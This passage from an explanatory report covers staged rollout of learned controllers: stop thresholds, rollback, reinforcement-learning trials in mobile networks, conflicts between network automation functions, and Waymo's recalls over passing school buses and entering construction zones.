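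Mobile network operators have less guidance. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, specifies in TS 28.105 how an operator's management software can request tests of a trained model and receive the results, but the operator decides which results are good enough. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that promotes open interfaces in radio networks, requires developers in its machine learning workflow to train and test a model before deploying it, but allows the model to continue learning on the live network afterward. Neither body requires a learned controller to perform as well as the one it replaces in the worst-served cell, so an operator that wants that protection has to write it into its own acceptance test.

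## Releasing in stages and watching for violations

A controller can pass its acceptance test and still fail on a road or in a cell unlike any in the test. Companies therefore hand over control gradually, so that a fault can show up while it affects only a few cars or customers.

### Handing over control

A cautious release goes through these steps:

1. Run the new controller in parallel with the old one. It receives the same live data and proposes actions, but the old controller stays in charge.
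2. Give the new controller a small area and limit how much it may change at once.
3. Decide in advance which results will end the trial.
4. Keep the old controller, or another safe fallback, ready to take over.
5. Widen the area only after results have stayed acceptable for an agreed time.

Running a policy in parallel exposes software crashes, late answers and absurd proposals without putting anyone at risk. But like an open-loop test, it doesn't show what would have happened if the proposals had been carried out. With antenna tilt, engineers can at least read each proposal before anyone acts on it.

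A network operator can start with a few dozen cells, change antenna tilt by at most one degree at a time and wait several days between changes. A developer of self-driving cars instead restricts the streets, top speed, weather and riders, and puts a safety driver behind the wheel. Smaller actions don't necessarily make driving safer, because steering half as far around a cyclist leaves the cyclist less room.

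Operators need to calculate how often a stop threshold would produce false alarms and how often it would miss real problems. Suppose each of 100 cells carries 2,000 calls a day and normally drops 1% of them, or 20, with each call's outcome independent of the others. If the operator withdraws the new controller from any cell that drops 30 or more calls in a day, chance alone will cause about two withdrawals a day. Raising the threshold to 40 cuts that to fewer than two a year, but a cell whose drop rate has risen to 1.5% then has only about a 5% chance of reaching it on a given day. With a weekly threshold of 190 dropped calls, compared with the normal 140, the operator would detect that cell in its first week about nine times in ten, with hardly any false alarms.

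Crashes are too rare for this kind of threshold, so a driving company has to act on traffic violations and near misses, sometimes after a single event.

Undoing a change is also easier in a network than in a fleet of cars. The operator can restore the old tilt angles by software, though it should restore a whole group of neighbouring cells together. If the controller tilted one antenna down and then adjusted the next to suit, restoring only one of them creates an untested combination. Changing the software across a fleet of cars can take days, so the immediate fallback is to restrict where the cars drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but fail to stop. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, as NHTSA recorded when it acknowledged the recall.

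| Step | Car | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Run in parallel | Shows the planner's choices but not how traffic would respond | Shows proposed settings, which engineers can review if the changes are slow |
| Limit exposure | Streets, speed, weather, riders, safety driver | Number of cells, size of each change, permitted range |
| Stop thresholds | Traffic violations and near misses | Dropped calls, coverage and congestion, by the day and by the week |
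| Way back | Restrict or stop the cars, then change the software over several days | Restore the old settings across a group of cells |
| Widen | More roads and cities, subject to permits | More cells, with new terrain and neighbours |

A company can get permission to expand before it starts operating in the new areas. On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended Waymo's permit to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo did not announce when it would start using the new areas, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

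### Reinforcement learning in Málaga and Ticino

Ericsson's article *AI* describes two live networks in which reinforcement learning chose the settings. In Málaga, the Spanish operator MásMóvil wanted faster downloads and less congestion in busy hours. The policy controlled the antenna tilt of 127 of the 267 4G cells in the trial area.

The policy trained in a simulator, then controlled the live antennas. It adjusted them in small steps, with eight rounds of changes in five weeks, and kept learning from the results. Engineers did not make or filter its decisions. Ericsson reports that busy-hour download speeds rose by 12% with similar traffic, and that congestion fell almost to zero.

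Each cell's reward also counted the effect on its closest neighbours, so the policy could not increase its reward by improving one cell if that harmed a neighbour more. The other 140 cells kept their tilts and supplied measurements for these rewards and for comparison. They are an imperfect comparison group because changing one cell's tilt also affects the cells around it. The article does not explain how the team chose the 127 cells.

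In the Málaga trial, the policy learned on a live network. Ericsson describes simulator training and small steps as the protection, and mentions no formal constraint or shield. Engineers can set how much the policy explores on the live network, but Ericsson doesn't give the level used in this trial, which an operator would need to repeat it.

Swisscom wanted its 4G cells in the Swiss region of Ticino to transmit less power, to make room under Switzerland's strict limit on radiated power for a new layer of 4G and 5G. The method worked out power settings for 100 of 163 cells in an emulator, a partial copy of the live network. Swisscom installed the final values directly, so the power policy did not learn on the live network. Tilt changes followed, using the same simulator-based approach as in Málaga, but Ericsson does not say whether the tilt policy kept learning in Ticino.

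After these changes, transmission power was 10% lower and download throughput 12% higher. Both can improve together because a cell that transmits less power interferes less with its neighbours. The team then repeated both stages to look for the method's limits. The total power cut reached 20%, but the throughput gain shrank to 5.5%, so downloads were about 6% slower than after the first pass. Swisscom wanted room under the power limit and may well have accepted the slower downloads. An operator interested mainly in speed would have done better to stop earlier, but would have had to measure after each pass to know this.

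### The trials of 2026

In Australia, Optus and Ericsson tested link adaptation software on a live 5G network. Critical Comms' *Optus and Ericsson use AI to boost 5G downlink performance* (2026) reports that the software uses reinforcement learning and increased cell throughput by more than 20% where the signal was medium to poor. The trial covered one site, and the companies planned to roll out the software gradually in the second half of 2026. They describe real-time inference, which means running a trained network, but do not clearly claim that the software keeps learning.

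Ericsson (2026) also reported large-scale trials with T-Mobile in the United States, in which a neural network predicts radio conditions to help schedule transmissions and choose data rates. It increased spectral efficiency by almost 10% and download throughput by up to 15% compared with the older rule-based methods. Ericsson adds that these results match earlier tests in smaller areas. This is the right check to make before widening a release further, although a few cells could still perform badly even if the average is similar.

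KDDI and Samsung used software to tune radio settings individually for hundreds of 5G cells in greater Tokyo. *Samsung’s AI RAN optimizer boosts KDDI 5G speeds up to 52%* (de Looper, 2026) reports that average peak-hour download throughput rose by 31%, and by as much as 52% in dense urban areas. The T-Mobile and KDDI accounts do not mention reinforcement learning, so neither is evidence that it works on a live network.

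| Operator | What the software sets | Reinforcement learning | Learning while live |
|---|---|---|---|
| MásMóvil | Antenna tilt | Yes | Yes |
| Swisscom | Power, then tilt | Yes | Power: no. Tilt: not stated |
| Optus | Data rate | Yes, according to the companies | Not stated |
| T-Mobile | Scheduling and data rate | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| KDDI | Several radio settings per cell | Not mentioned | Not stated |

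All the performance figures come from the vendors and operators. De Looper notes that KDDI and Samsung published no data on dropped calls, failed handovers or latency, and warns that software rewarded for total throughput could favour busy cells over quiet rural ones. The other accounts have similar gaps. None of them reports a breach of a service limit or a return to the old settings, but this is weak evidence that neither happened, because the companies chose which results to publish.

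### Several functions changing one cell

A network operator may automate many settings separately. One function balances load between cells, another prevents failed handovers, and others save power or adjust antenna tilt. Each function can pass its own trial and still cause problems when it runs alongside the others.

Sometimes two functions adjust the same setting. Suppose cell A is overloaded, and the load-balancing function moves the handover threshold by 2 decibels so that phones at the edge switch to cell B sooner. Some switch too soon and lose their calls. The handover function then moves the threshold back, which overloads A again. The two can keep undoing each other's changes indefinitely, even though each works as designed.

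Functions that change different settings can also conflict. Suppose an operator requires coverage for 95% of the phones in a cell, and the cell now covers 98%. Lowering the power would reduce coverage to 96%, and so would tilting the beam down. Doing both would reduce it to 92%, because many phones at the edge have enough signal to stay connected after either change but not after both. Each function would therefore meet the requirement when tested alone, but the cell would fail it when both run.

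Learning makes this harder because a tilt policy trained with fixed power settings has learned what each tilt does at those settings. If a separate function later lowers the power, the same action in the same observed state has a different result. If both functions learn live, each keeps adjusting to the other's changing behaviour.

An operator can prevent direct clashes by letting only one function control each setting. For settings that affect each other, it can lock a cell after every change until it has measured the effect. Locks delay other changes, though. At Málaga's pace, three functions taking turns would each get one round of changes about every two weeks. Swisscom's order of power first and tilt second is a simple version of taking turns. The operator can also rank the functions' aims, as a rulebook does for traffic rules, so that protecting emergency coverage overrides saving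 power.

Another option is to train one policy to control both settings. It can learn that low power and a steep tilt work badly together, but it has more combinations to learn. With three choices for tilt and three for power, each cell has nine possible actions at every decision. A single policy would also make it harder to withdraw only the part that causes trouble.

Link adaptation acts far too often for locks of this kind to work, so slower functions have to treat it as part of the network. Replacing link adaptation can therefore invalidate what they have learned, and the operator should then measure their performance again.

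Conflicts between functions also complicate testing and rollback. Five functions give 31 combinations with at least one switched on, and testing each function alone covers only five of them. Restoring one function's old settings may not restore the old performance, because the other functions have since adapted to the new settings.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Conflicting aims also led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.

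Waymo issued new driving software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. With this version, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed not to impede priority vehicles, including school buses, and the August version changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, it sometimes classified the stopped car as being in the bus's way and moved the car on.

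The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo found the violation through its own monitoring. Between 25 September and 14 November, the company received 12 citations that it links to this fault. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a case in Atlanta.

On 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company said the fault had caused no collisions.

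A gradual release could easily have missed this fault. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace, twelve citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles, so a trial stage of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation. The true rate of violations was higher, because some led to no citation, but ordinary driving is an inefficient way to look for them. Testers would find such a fault much sooner by repeating encounters with school buses in a simulator or on a test track, provided they thought to include those encounters.

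### Violations after the fix

Waymo said it believed the new software did better than human drivers around school buses. However, the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet, but that can't explain the later incidents. By 5 December the district knew of 20 incidents, and its spokesman told CBS News that the twentieth citation came after the fix (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). By late January the count was 23, according to Education Week (2026).

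School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving. On 24 November, Topka, who headed NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo would have given fewer rides under such a restriction, but children would have been protected while engineers checked the fix.

One later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigator NTSB, gives this account as preliminary. NTSB is still investigating the probable cause.

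The fix was meant to stop cars from prioritizing getting out of the way. In this case, the car had stopped and asked for help, and it moved because the answer was wrong. Correcting one cause of a violation does not remove the others. Human mentors also make a car safer only if they can see the scene well and answer correctly.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so "better than human drivers" is a weak standard here. A car could meet it and still pass buses illegally.

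NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

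"Most" is also hard to interpret without the totals. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, the total count is marked as confidential in NHTSA's filing. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards may be much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three.

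Waymo's record since March would be consistent with such a fall, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. A district without such cameras would probably count fewer violations, even if the cars behaved the same way.

No source found so far links the fault to reinforcement learning. Waymo attributes it to a changed prediction method and the priority given to not impeding other vehicles, and hand-written software can have both problems. The case matters for learned controllers because it shows how hard it is to validate a fix, even when the company has identified a cause, owns every car and can update them all within two weeks.

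### Construction zones and the return to the freeway

Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones followed a similar course, with more visible stages. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

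On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Groups of cars made the same mistake because they all ran the same system. A software fault can affect every car that reaches the same cones, whereas one human driver's mistake seldom leads the next driver to repeat it. If operations stop only after a daily review, several cars can therefore make the mistake before then. An automatic rule could close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car reports unexpected cones.

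The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help more. According to its updated filing with NHTSA, the company began the software update on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public riders returned later, on 29 July in Phoenix, with other cities to follow, and that they had to join a list and wait for approval.

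This staged release included simulation, testing and a gradual return, but it still failed. On 5 November, more than four months after the cars began returning to freeways, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

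The cars entered the November closure despite Waymo's validation layer. Waymo has not said whether the layer did not treat the closure as a violation or missed the same signs the driving model missed.

An overall crash rate would give little warning of a fault like this. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* cites an insurance industry study that found a crash rate 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, though according to the study, reporting differences make such comparisons difficult. Even if the figure is right, a car can avoid most ordinary crashes and still drive at speed towards people repairing a road. Waymo needs a separate threshold for construction-zone entries.

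Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws, and repeated or severe cases can lead to a permit suspension, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Emergency officials can now also order driverless cars out of an area, Sierra Daily News reports.

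On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. In a statement confirming the restriction, quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

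Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. To bring driverless cars back to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.
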